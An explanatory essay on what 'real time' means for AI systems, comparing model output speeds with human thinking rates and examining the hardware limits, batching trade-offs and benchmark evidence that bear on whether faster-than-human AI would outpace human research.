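# When AI will run in real time, and whether it would then outpace human research

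## What "real time" means for an AI system

An AI system runs in real time when one copy of it keeps pace with a person doing the same work, or with the events it has to respond to. Engineers have long applied the term to programs that must deliver a result before a deadline, such as the one that controls a car's anti-lock brakes. Writers on the future of AI use it more loosely. Some treat human pace as a threshold, and think AI will change little until it is faster than a person but will soon afterward learn and do research at a rate people cannot match.

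Suppose a machine could do everything a scientist does, equally well, but needed a month of running time for each hour of the scientist's work. A scientist works about 2,000 hours a year, so the machine would need 2,000 months, or about 167 years, to do one year of that work. What would change in the world if someone built it, and what would change once engineers had sped it up to match the scientist's pace? At that speed, running day and night, it would complete more than four working years in every calendar year.

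The speed ratio is the number of hours of human-equivalent work that one copy does in one hour of clock time, so a ratio of 1 is human speed. A machine that takes a 30-day month, or 720 hours, to do one hour of human-equivalent work has a ratio of 1/720, or about 0.0014.

The ratio compares work of equal quality, and speed and quality are separate properties. Steve Newman's *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (2023) lists speed, quality, cost and availability among ten parameters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. In Newman's view, a human-level AGI that cost $1,000 an hour to run would be a "laboratory curiosity", however fast it was. A mediocre writer will probably never produce a great novel, however much time they get. A system can also do high-quality work slowly, as chess programs once did.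 A commenter on the essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recalls that in 1997 chess programs on consumer hardware could play at the level of the best humans, but only if given orders of magnitude more time. Playing that well at tournament pace took a supercomputer, IBM's Deep Blue.

### Tokens, training and inference

Most current forecasts concern language models, which read and write text in units called tokens. A token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Reasoning models also generate tokens that the user never sees to work through a problem before they answer. These tokens take time to generate too, so a one-line reply can follow a long wait.

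Each new token usually takes one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network. The pass yields a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that generation is serial because each step depends on the token before it, so pass 500 cannot start until pass 499 has finished. Reading a prompt is faster because all its tokens already exist and the hardware can process them together.

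Running a finished model is called inference. During training, which comes earlier, developers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, by running it over very large amounts of data. Developers training a model care mostly about the total number of tokens processed per second. During inference, they also care about latency, the delay between an input and the system's response. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights.

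A worked example shows how these quantities combine. Take a model that writes 60 tokens per second and needs 200,000 tokens, most of them hidden reasoning, for a job that takes a person two hours. It finishes in 3,333 seconds, or about 56 minutes. The general formula is:

speed ratio = (person's time in seconds × tokens per second) ÷ tokens needed

In this example, the ratio is 7,200 seconds × 60 tokens per second ÷ 200,000 tokens, or about 2.2. If the model needs ten times as many tokens, because it explores more dead ends or checks its work more often, the job takes over nine hours and the ratio drops to about 0.2, even though the model writes as fast as before. The break-even point is 432,000 tokens. The model also loses its advantage if the original job includes 65 minutes in which it can only wait for a program to run, which brings the total to just over two hours.

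### Serial speed and throughput

The 60 tokens per second in that example is a serial speed, the rate at which one copy completes steps that depend on each other. Throughput is the total output of all copies together. Running more copies on more hardware raises throughput but does not shorten a chain of dependent steps. Similarly, nine people cannot finish a job in one day if it has nine steps that each take a day and each step needs the result of the one before.

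Frederick Brooks (1975) made this point about software projects in *The Mythical Man-Month*, using the example of pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He added that even work that can be divided may gain less than expected from extra workers, because they have to coordinate. If each of n workers must coordinate with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for two workers and 36 for nine.

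The two measures give very different results for the slow scientist-machine. Together, 720 copies of it have the same throughput as one scientist who never sleeps. In a month, they could answer 720 unrelated questions that would each take the scientist an hour, but a single line of inquiry with 720 successive steps of that size would take them 60 years.

On a given set of chips, an operator has to trade the speed of each request against total throughput. *All About Transformer Inference* calculates the theoretical limits for a model with 13 billion weights on eight of Google's AI chips. With one request, the system can generate about 200 tokens per second. With 16 requests at once, the total rises to 788, but each request receives only about 49 because every step takes four times as long. Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) describes a larger version of this trade, in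 which an operator can in principle replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times faster, but total throughput falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, 125 copies running at five times human speed become one copy running at 125 times human speed, and total output falls to a fifth.

AI can therefore have higher total throughput than people even if each copy works no faster than a person. Real time, as defined here, refers to the serial speed of one copy.

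### Four meanings of real time

Even for one copy, people use the phrase in at least four ways.

**Thinking at human speed** means taking mental steps at the rate a person does. Steinhardt puts the human rate of thought at 380 words (about 500 tokens) per minute. OpenAI's GPT-4 roughly matched that rate in April 2023. The comparison is loose because a word of model output may represent more or less reasoning than a word of human thought.

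**Responding before a deadline.** In this sense, a system runs in real time if it responds before a deadline set by its environment. A brake controller has to act within a fraction of a second, and once it reliably does so, further speed brings no benefit. A correct answer that arrives late may be worthless. In *VideoGameBench* (2025), a test in which AI models play commercial video games such as *Doom II*, the models took so long to choose an action that the situation in the game had changed by the time they returned it. *VideoGameBench* therefore added a version that pauses the game while the model computes, so that the quality of its decisions can be measured separately from their speed.

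In one sense, an AI system runs in real time if it **finishes a whole task as soon as an expert would**. The speed ratio measures this. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, students had two sessions of 4.5 hours each. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others they solved. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model reached a gold-medal score within the students' time limit.

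Video games show a similar change over a longer task. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that Gemini 2.5 Pro took 813 hours to complete *Pokémon Blue* on its first run and 406.5 on its second. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which *Hurtling through 2026* describes as not far from a typical ten-year-old's time. The games and the software connecting the models to them differed, so the figures only roughly indicate the rate of improvement.

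**Learning from events as they happen.** A person who loses a game can learn from it and play differently the next day. When an AI system makes lasting improvements like this while in use, researchers call it continual learning. Ordinary inference does not change a model's weights, so the model has to carry its lessons forward in some other form, such as written notes. The research group Epoch AI tested this by having AI agents play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times and take notes as they went. The agents struggled to learn from their own play. Even with a strategy guide from an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21 and still scored well below an expert human's 20.

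Responding in time and learning from events can depend on each other. The programmer John Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that he had made real-time operation a design constraint for his AGI research. He wanted a system that could take part in a video call, partly so that people could teach it through conversation, much as adults teach a child.

A system can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 games and web tasks that keep moving while the model thinks. One was Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five pieces in a row, here with a limit of ten seconds per move. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit, then repeatedly checked the coordinates of its first move and ran out of time, producing 1,501 tokens in 12.52 seconds. That is about 120 tokens per second, some 14 times Steinhardt's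 figure for human thought. The model was far faster than real time by the standard of thinking speed, but it missed a deadline that a person could meet.

The same pattern appears across the whole test. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped during inference and 14% when it kept running. Slow servers could have caused the drop, so Tang and colleagues also tried an artificial clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens, regardless of hardware speed. On that clock, Opus 5 completed 30% at high effort and 44% at low effort, so the extra reasoning, which had helped when the clock was stopped, now lowered its score.

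People did not always keep up with events either. Human volunteers succeeded in 72% of attempts at the games, compared with 32% for the best AI agent. On the web tasks, where they had to learn unfamiliar rules before time ran out, the volunteers succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 52% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Whether it is harder for an AI to match a person or to keep up with events therefore depends on the task.

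### The threshold thesis

The idea that real time is a turning point combines two claims.

1. **Little happens below real time.** As long as one copy works more slowly than a person, the effects of AI stay limited, even if its work is as good as a person's.
2. **Machines outpace human research above real time.** Once one copy works faster than a person, AI systems learn and make discoveries faster than people can.

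Carmack came close to the first claim when he said he was not worried about an AGI running at a thousandth of the normal speed. Steinhardt leans toward the second in his essay. He predicts that the language models of 2030 will run at about five times human speed and will, at a minimum, accelerate many areas of research. But he cautions that such a model should be seen as a "sped-up worker" with an unusual mix of skills rather than a sped-up human.

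The claim about research also involves two steps. The first is that a system that runs faster will learn faster. *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, a commentary on Steinhardt's forecast, treats the pace of learning as basically the product of how fast each copy works and how many copies run, setting other technical details aside. The second step, from learning faster to discovering more, has to allow for any part of research that doesn't speed up with the machine, such as a laboratory experiment that takes a week.

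Neither claim implies the other. Thousands of slow copies working on separate problems might have large effects even if each ran well below human speed, but we still wouldn't know what happens above human speed. It is also possible that slow machines matter very little and fast ones spend most of their time waiting for experiments. The four meanings of real time add a further difficulty, because a forecast of when models will think at human speed doesn't predict when they will learn from events as they happen, and the claim about research depends on both abilities.

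## How fast AI models think compared with people

The simplest way to compare thinking speeds is to count words. Steinhardt's figure of 380 words per minute for human thought comes from a study of inner speech. At 1.33 tokens per word, that is about 8.4 tokens per second, so dividing a model's output speed by 8.4 gives its speed relative to a person's. If a token of model output accomplished as much as a token of human thought, a model would need about 30,000 tokens to do an hour of human work. The two-hour job in the earlier worked example took 200,000 tokens, or 100,000 per hour of human work, which is more than three times as many.

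People speak at about 160 words per minute, read at about 300 and can follow speech at about 400. They think in flashes of words rather than whole sentences, so the study of inner speech produced two rates, 380 words per minute for the flashes themselves and about 4,200 when each one is expanded into a full sentence. Steinhardt chose 380 as the human rate, which is close to the rates for reading and listening. The higher rate, about 93 tokens per second, could also be justified because models tend to write out their reasoning at length.

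Lev McKinney made the first such measurements in April 2023 for Steinhardt's essay. He asked each model to count upward from 1 and cut it off after a set number of tokens, between 100 and 1,900. Fitting a line to the times separated the initial delay from the time per token. GPT-4 produced 370 words per minute, and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,200, or 3.2 times as many. By the time Steinhardt published the essay, GPT-4 had sped up to about 540 words per minute.

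### Output speeds in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes speeds for most models on the market. Its *Comparison of Models* defines output speed as the number of output tokens divided by the total request time, including the wait for the first token. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model of November 2026, writes 103 tokens per second at its highest effort setting, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September and since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra, is about half as fast, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 between the two, at 52.8 tokens per second.

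Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Specialized chips, which move data less during each forward pass, are faster still. The chip company Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second in a service called Ultrafast (Er 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). In October 2026, Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet set a goal of 3,000 tokens per second (Lagonsin 2026, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*).

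| System | Tokens per second | Speed ratio (human thought = 8.4 tokens per second) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8.2 | 1.0 | Steinhardt |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, April 2023 | 27 | 3.2 | Steinhardt |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 49 | 5.4 to 5.8 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 6.3 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 103 | 12 | Artificial Analysis |
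| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to about 260 | up to 31 | calculated from Franzen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 89 | Er |
| Gimlet and Cerebras (goal) | up to 3,000 | up to about 360 | Lagonsin |

By this measure, leading models passed human speed in 2023 and now run at 5 to 12 times human speed in ordinary service, already matching or exceeding Steinhardt's prediction for 2030. But the result depends heavily on the human rate chosen. If people think at 4,200 words per minute, GPT-6 Astra thinks at half human speed and Fable 5.2 at 1.1 times, and only the paid fast modes and specialized chips are clearly faster than people.

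### Ten bits per second

Thinking speed can also be measured in information instead of words. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this is the number of binary, or yes-or-no, decisions a person can make in a second. The two biologists based the estimate on about a century of published studies, not new experiments (Caltech Magazine, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*).

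The method is to count the different things a person could have done or perceived in a given time, express that count as a power of two, and divide the exponent by the number of seconds. An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or two per second. With five characters per word and about one bit per character, that gives:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

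A character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

To check whether finger speed is the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks where people only take information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Another, who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, took in about 5 bits per second.

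This yardstick gives a lower human speed, so models look faster by comparison. If a token is four characters long and each character carries one bit, 10 bits per second equals 2.5 tokens per second. At that rate, GPT-4 would have run at over three times human speed in April 2023, while Fable 5.2 would run at about 41 times and Ultrafast at up to 300 times. The conversion is rough because the one-bit figure describes ordinary English, and much of what models write is computer code or repetitive reasoning.

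The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover when they trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate." For conscious tasks, he found the argument "pretty airtight." Zheng and Meister consider one kind of unconscious processing, the way early visual experience rewires the brain. When researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, parts of the animals' visual cortex reorganized. But narrowing the range of angles from 360 degrees to 40 conveys only log₂(360/40), or about 3 bits. This answers the claim that the brain unconsciously absorbs vast amounts of detail, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about controlling the body.

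The more serious gap for comparing people with AI is that the measure reflects the range of possible results but not the effort of choosing well among them. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second. A program that picks moves at random could lose every game while producing thousands of bits per second.

### Clock speed, quality and total computation

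Comparing hardware gives a much larger ratio. Synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times per second, while the clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times per second. This ratio suggests that machines could think at least ten million times faster than people.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* disputes this calculation, arguing that a clock tick does not correspond to any useful step of thought. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even a tiny matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications in a row, so one forward pass takes about 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to 50 tokens per second. Models in late 2026 have passed that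 limit, by a factor of 15 on specialized chips, but they are still nowhere near ten million times faster than people.

According to the author's comments on the essay, speed means little without quality. A program can produce random tokens very quickly, and improving quality tends to take more time. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5, yet it would be odd to call GPT-3.5 the faster thinker on any demanding problem. The reasoning that makes GPT-4 a faster thinker than a person would also make a pocket calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4. The machine's lead also varies greatly by task. It is about 20-fold for producing text, if a person types one word per second, and at least ten-billion-fold for multiplying large numbers.

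The author prefers to compare thinking speed by total computation. By one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, while one forward pass of a large model at the time took between 10¹¹ and 10¹². A computer matching the brain's estimated rate could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. By this measure, the models were not thinking faster than people in any meaningful sense, whatever their output speed.

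Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that the estimate for the brain describes the computation happening inside it. That may indicate how much computation a detailed brain simulation would need, but another process could reach the same conclusions with far less. Another commenter argued that serial speed matters more than throughput for the pace of history, since a researcher who thinks ten times faster gets through decades of thought in a few years. Neither throughput nor total computation measures serial speed.

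The most useful reply came from a commenter who accepted the point about calculators and argued that speed is only defined relative to a task. If only one of two systems can solve a problem, their speeds on it can't be compared. If both can, we can compare how long they take, preferably on the hardest problems that both can solve. By that test a calculator is faster than GPT-4 at arithmetic, and the commenter judged the language models of the time to be 10 to 100 times faster than people on tasks both could do. The author answered that this measures speed on a range of tasks, not a general speed of thought. That seems right, but a general speed of thought may not exist, and the test has the advantage of holding quality fixed.

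The same commenter added that future systems might again become slower than people at hard problems, while staying faster at easy ones, if they searched through many possibilities to improve their answers. Reasoning models now trade speed for better answers in a similar way, by generating thousands of hidden tokens before responding.

### Time per task

The two models at the center of the table, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, show how much this matters. Artificial Analysis runs models on an index of nine tests covering office work, programming, science and factual knowledge, and reports the average inference time per task. With both models at maximum effort, Fable 5.2 generates tokens about twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra but takes 44.1 minutes per task, compared with 19.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Multiplying time by speed gives roughly 270,000 tokens per task for Fable 5.2 and 52,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable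 5.2 also scores higher, at 65 points to 57, so some of the extra time produces better work. Of 73 comparable models, it ranks first for intelligence and 72nd for time per task.

Measured by words, Fable 5.2 works at 12 times human speed, so its 44.1 minutes on each task would count as about nine hours of human thought. But if a person could do the same task equally well in two hours, the true speed ratio would be 2.7. If the person needed only half an hour, the ratio would be 0.7, and the model would be slower than real time despite writing 103 tokens per second.

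A single model can also vary a great deal. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons. Its output speed hardly changes between them, but the Artificial Analysis figures for time and score do:

| Effort setting | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer begins | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 | 3 | 43 |
| Medium | 6.6 | 6 | 52 |
| High | 8.0 | 37 | 55 |
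| Extra high | 9.4 | 97 | 55 |
| Maximum | 19.2 | 200 | 57 |

Going from high to maximum effort more than doubles the time for two extra points. Developers can make a model faster by generating tokens more quickly or by training it to need fewer of them. OpenAI has done well at reducing token use. In November 2026, its models held every position except Fable 5.2's on the frontier of score against tokens used, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model is on this frontier if no other model scores higher with fewer tokens.

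Agents also spend time waiting for other programs, and faster token generation does not shorten that wait. An agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing a command to a program such as a web browser, waiting for the result, reading it and deciding what to do next. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Ultrafast's output speed was 11 times as high as Fable 5's. Er reports that Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes, which makes Ultrafast 7 times as fast overall. Part of the gap between 11 and 7 may come from the two models using different numbers of tokens.

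Failed attempts also add to the time a task takes. If each attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p, and someone can recognize success at once, the expected time to a correct result is t/p. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether models can operate a computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Treating the scores as success rates, the expected times are 55 and 114 minutes. These estimates are optimistic because a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

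### People and AI on the same tasks

The most direct test is to time people and AI systems on the same work, as in the Mathematical Olympiad results described earlier. For office work, OpenAI's GDPval (2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design, took the professionals an average of about seven hours. OpenAI found that leading models completed them roughly 100 times faster, which would mean about four minutes each. That counts only inference time, not the hours people spend checking a model's work and fitting it into a larger project. Expert graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the tasks. The 100-fold speedup therefore applies only to work that the models did well enough to use unchanged.

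Models did far worse on speed when they had to operate a computer through its screen. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents could take tens of minutes over tasks that people usually finish in a few. The agents called a large model at nearly every step to plan the next action and reflect on the last one, and these calls took up most of the time. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones. Even the highest-scoring agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Computer use has since become faster. OpenAI combined GPT-6 Astra with new software for controlling a computer and measured a 1.9-fold speedup on another test, Mind2Web. It now advertises that the model can do many time-consuming everyday tasks "faster than you can."

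In 2025, AI models could be about 100 times as fast as people on tasks that consisted mainly of reading and writing documents, but much slower than people on tasks that required many small actions on a screen. Nobody could have predicted both results from a single output speed in tokens per second.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a widely quoted measure of AI progress called the "time horizon," which is easy to mistake for a speed. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around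 50 minutes.

The 50 minutes are human working time. Claude's time horizon would have been the same whether it spent five minutes or five hours on such a task. A longer time horizon shows that a model can handle work that takes people longer, but calculating a speed ratio also requires knowing how long the model took on the tasks it completed.

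## What limits how fast a model can run

A language model's output speed depends mainly on how quickly its hardware can move data, because the arithmetic takes far less time. The model's weights sit in memory chips beside the processor, which has room for only a tiny fraction of them. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use to run large models, has 80 gigabytes of memory but only about 50 megabytes of storage on the processor itself. For each token, the processor therefore has to load all the weights again, piece by piece, overwriting each piece after using it. It can't write several tokens during one load, because each token depends on the one before.

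Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB in all, and runs on eight H100s. Together the chips can read 26.8 terabytes (26,800 GB) per second, so loading the weights once takes:

140 GB ÷ 26,800 GB per second = 0.0052 seconds

Loading the weights takes 5.2 milliseconds per token, so one copy can write at most about 190 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes less than 0.02 milliseconds, about 1/300 as long. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 140 billion operations, and the eight chips can do up to 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

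### Communication, layers and context

Real systems don't reach 190 tokens per second on this hardware without further optimization, because other delays add to the loading time. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) combines these delays into a mathematical model of how fast and how cheaply a given set of chips can run a given language model.

One delay comes from communication. When eight chips share a layer, each computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next multiplication can begin. A standard layer has four multiplications in a row, so a model with 80 layers needs about 320 exchanges between chips for every token. On eight H100s, each exchange takes about 9 microseconds even if the chips send very little data. Starting each multiplication takes another 4 microseconds. Erdil also assumes that memory delivers only 75% of its advertised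 bandwidth. These figures cut the speed in the example by more than half:

| Delays included | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Loading weights at full bandwidth | 5.2 | 191 |
| Loading weights at 75% of full bandwidth | 7.0 | 144 |
| The same, plus 320 exchanges between chips | 9.8 | 102 |
| The same, plus starting 320 multiplications | 11.1 | 90 |

On newer hardware, fixed delays make up an even larger share of the time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examined Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that together can read 576 terabytes per second. At that speed, loading the weights (500 GB in a compact format) should take 0.9 milliseconds. Epoch AI then fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of the model's previous version and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per forward pass. With that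 delay, even unlimited bandwidth would allow at most about 200 passes per second.

A model's layers have to run in sequence, so adding layers slows it down. Several chips can split a wide layer, but none of them can start layer 41 before layer 40 is finished. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the shortest possible time per token is proportional to the number of layers but only to the two-thirds power of their width. Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles the time, while doubling the width adds only about 59%, even though it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

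Developers usually make larger models both deeper and wider. Erdil found that the speed of such models falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this rule well. The best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Given the smallest model's time, the rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

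The square-root rule applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models instead send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts", so a single request needs only some of the weights. But when the system handles many requests at once, different tokens use different experts, so the chips load nearly all the weights anyway.

The last delay grows as the text gets longer. A model stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole text for every new token. It has to read the entire cache to produce the next token. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, the cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the chips have to read 36 GB of cache for every new token, on top of 244 GB of weights.

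*SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu et al., 2026) measured the effect by having a small model, with 7 billion weights, write up to a million tokens in one response. At 128,000 tokens, the longest response that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5 allow, writing took 24% longer than it would have at the model's speed on short responses. Writing a million tokens took 1.8 times as long as a straight-line projection from 131,000 tokens. A model therefore writes more slowly as its chain of reasoning grows, although the slowdown should be smaller in models whose weights are larger relative to their cache.

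### Batching and the price of speed

Because the arithmetic takes much less time than loading the weights, chips that serve one request spend almost all their time waiting for weights to load. Operators therefore process many requests together, which is called batching. The chips load each piece of the weights once and apply it to the next token of every request in the batch. In the example above, up to about 300 requests could share each load before the arithmetic took longer than the loading. If nothing else slowed the system down, each of those 300 users would get the same speed as a user served alone, at about 1/300 of the cost.

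In practice, every extra request slows the others a little. Users can share the weights but not the cache, because each user's text is different. With Mistral Large 2 and contexts of 100,000 tokens, the caches of seven users hold about as much data as the weights. Each request also adds to the data that chips have to exchange.

The industry group MLCommons measured both ends of this trade-off in November 2026 on a Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-chip rack from Nvidia. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the rack produced 48,929 tokens per second when handling 1,536 requests at once, but each user got only 31.9 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 160.9 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804. The rack costs about the same to run either way, so each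 token costs far more when it handles only five requests.

Erdil plotted this trade-off as curves of cost against serial speed, assuming that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Each curve ends at a maximum speed that no amount of money can raise on that hardware. Adding chips reduces the time each one spends loading weights but increases the time they spend exchanging data, and past a certain number of chips the increase exceeds the saving. For each of five models, the table lists a setup that balances speed against price and the fastest setup at any price. The GPT-4 figures rely on an outside report of its design, and all the figures assume that a smaller model drafts the text, a method described below.

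| Model | Balanced speed (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens | Maximum speed (tokens per second) | Chips for maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 | 48 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 106 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 | 14 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | $0.54 | 199 | 125 |

Running a model at close to its maximum speed is very expensive. For Llama 3 70B to reach its maximum of 189 tokens per second, an operator would have to devote 24 chips to a single request. That costs $48 an hour for about 680,000 tokens, or $70 per million, which is 260 times the balanced price for 1.8 times the speed. At a slightly lower speed, the operator could share the chips among several requests and pay much less per token.

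Customers pay extra for speed. Erdil found that the speeds providers offered in 2024 made sense if a token's value rose with about the cube of the speed, so that doubling the speed made a token worth about eight times as much.

### How far Steinhardt's trade holds

Steinhardt's rule describes a much better trade-off, in which a k²-fold gain in speed reduces throughput only k-fold. The rule follows from the geometry of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes n³ multiplications, but each grid contains only n² numbers. If an operator cuts the job into k parts along each of its three dimensions, each chip gets one of k³ blocks, with 1/k³ of the arithmetic and 1/k² of the data. When moving data is the bottleneck, the job therefore finishes k² times sooner. Since it uses k³ times as many chips, each chip does 1/k as much work in a given time.

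With k = 2, eight times as many chips make the model four times faster at half the efficiency. Steinhardt thought speedups of at least 100-fold might be possible this way.

Erdil's analysis suggests that the rule stops working long before that on ordinary hardware. The rule accounts for the amount of data that chips have to move, but not for the delay that each exchange adds regardless of how much data it carries, which grows as more chips take part. For Llama 3 70B, the balanced setup uses seven chips, so under the rule k = 5 would require 875 chips and produce about 2,700 tokens per second. In Erdil's model, the maximum is 189 tokens per second with 24 chips, and adding more slows it down.

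For the five models in the table, the fastest setup is 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the balanced one. So on H100s, a model that ran at five times human speed in a balanced setup could reach about eight to ten times human speed, not the 125 times in Steinhardt's example. An operator who started with a slower and cheaper setup could speed the model up by a larger factor.

The MLCommons results also show a worse tradeoff between speed and throughput than Steinhardt's. Cutting the number of requests from 1,536 to five made each user's output 5 times as fast. Under Steinhardt's tradeoff, that would have reduced throughput by a factor of about 2.2, but it fell by a factor of 61. This probably overstates how much throughput must be given up for speed, because a rack with five requests may have been able to handle many more at nearly the same speed.

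### Drafting, parallel generation and specialized chips

Operators can also avoid some of these delays, most commonly through speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. The large model can check the whole draft in one forward pass because all the tokens already exist, as they do in a prompt. The software keeps a drafted token if the large model gave it at least as high a probability as the small model did. If the large model's probability was lower, say half as high, the software keeps the token half the time. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token, using a formula that corrects for the small model's errors. The output has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written everything itself.

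If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a draft of five tokens yields an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. Longer drafts help less and less, because one early rejection discards every token after it, and at 80% the average cannot exceed five. Drafting also takes time. Erdil calculated that the method would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost per token. Epoch AI found that the best current versions triple the rate at which a system generates tokens for a given number of users.

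Developers can also reduce the delays by changing the model's design. Storing each weight in half as many bits cuts the time per token by about 20%, though the loss of precision can reduce quality. Some of Google's PaLM models run two parts of each layer in parallel instead of in sequence, which can reduce the number of exchanges per layer from four to two.

Parallel generation saves time by producing several pieces of text at once. The writer Gwern suggests in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that a model could run several short lines of reasoning side by side and keep the best, instead of following one long line. While waiting for a user to answer a question, it could also prepare responses to the most likely answers. These methods can't speed up a series of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before.

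Specialized chips reduce the loading time by keeping the weights on the processor. A chip made by Groq can read its own memory at up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100, but that memory holds only about 230 megabytes, so a 140 GB model would need more than 600 chips. Despite the higher bandwidth, Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips in 2024. Erdil's model predicts a gap of about this size, because faster memory doesn't shorten the delays between chips.

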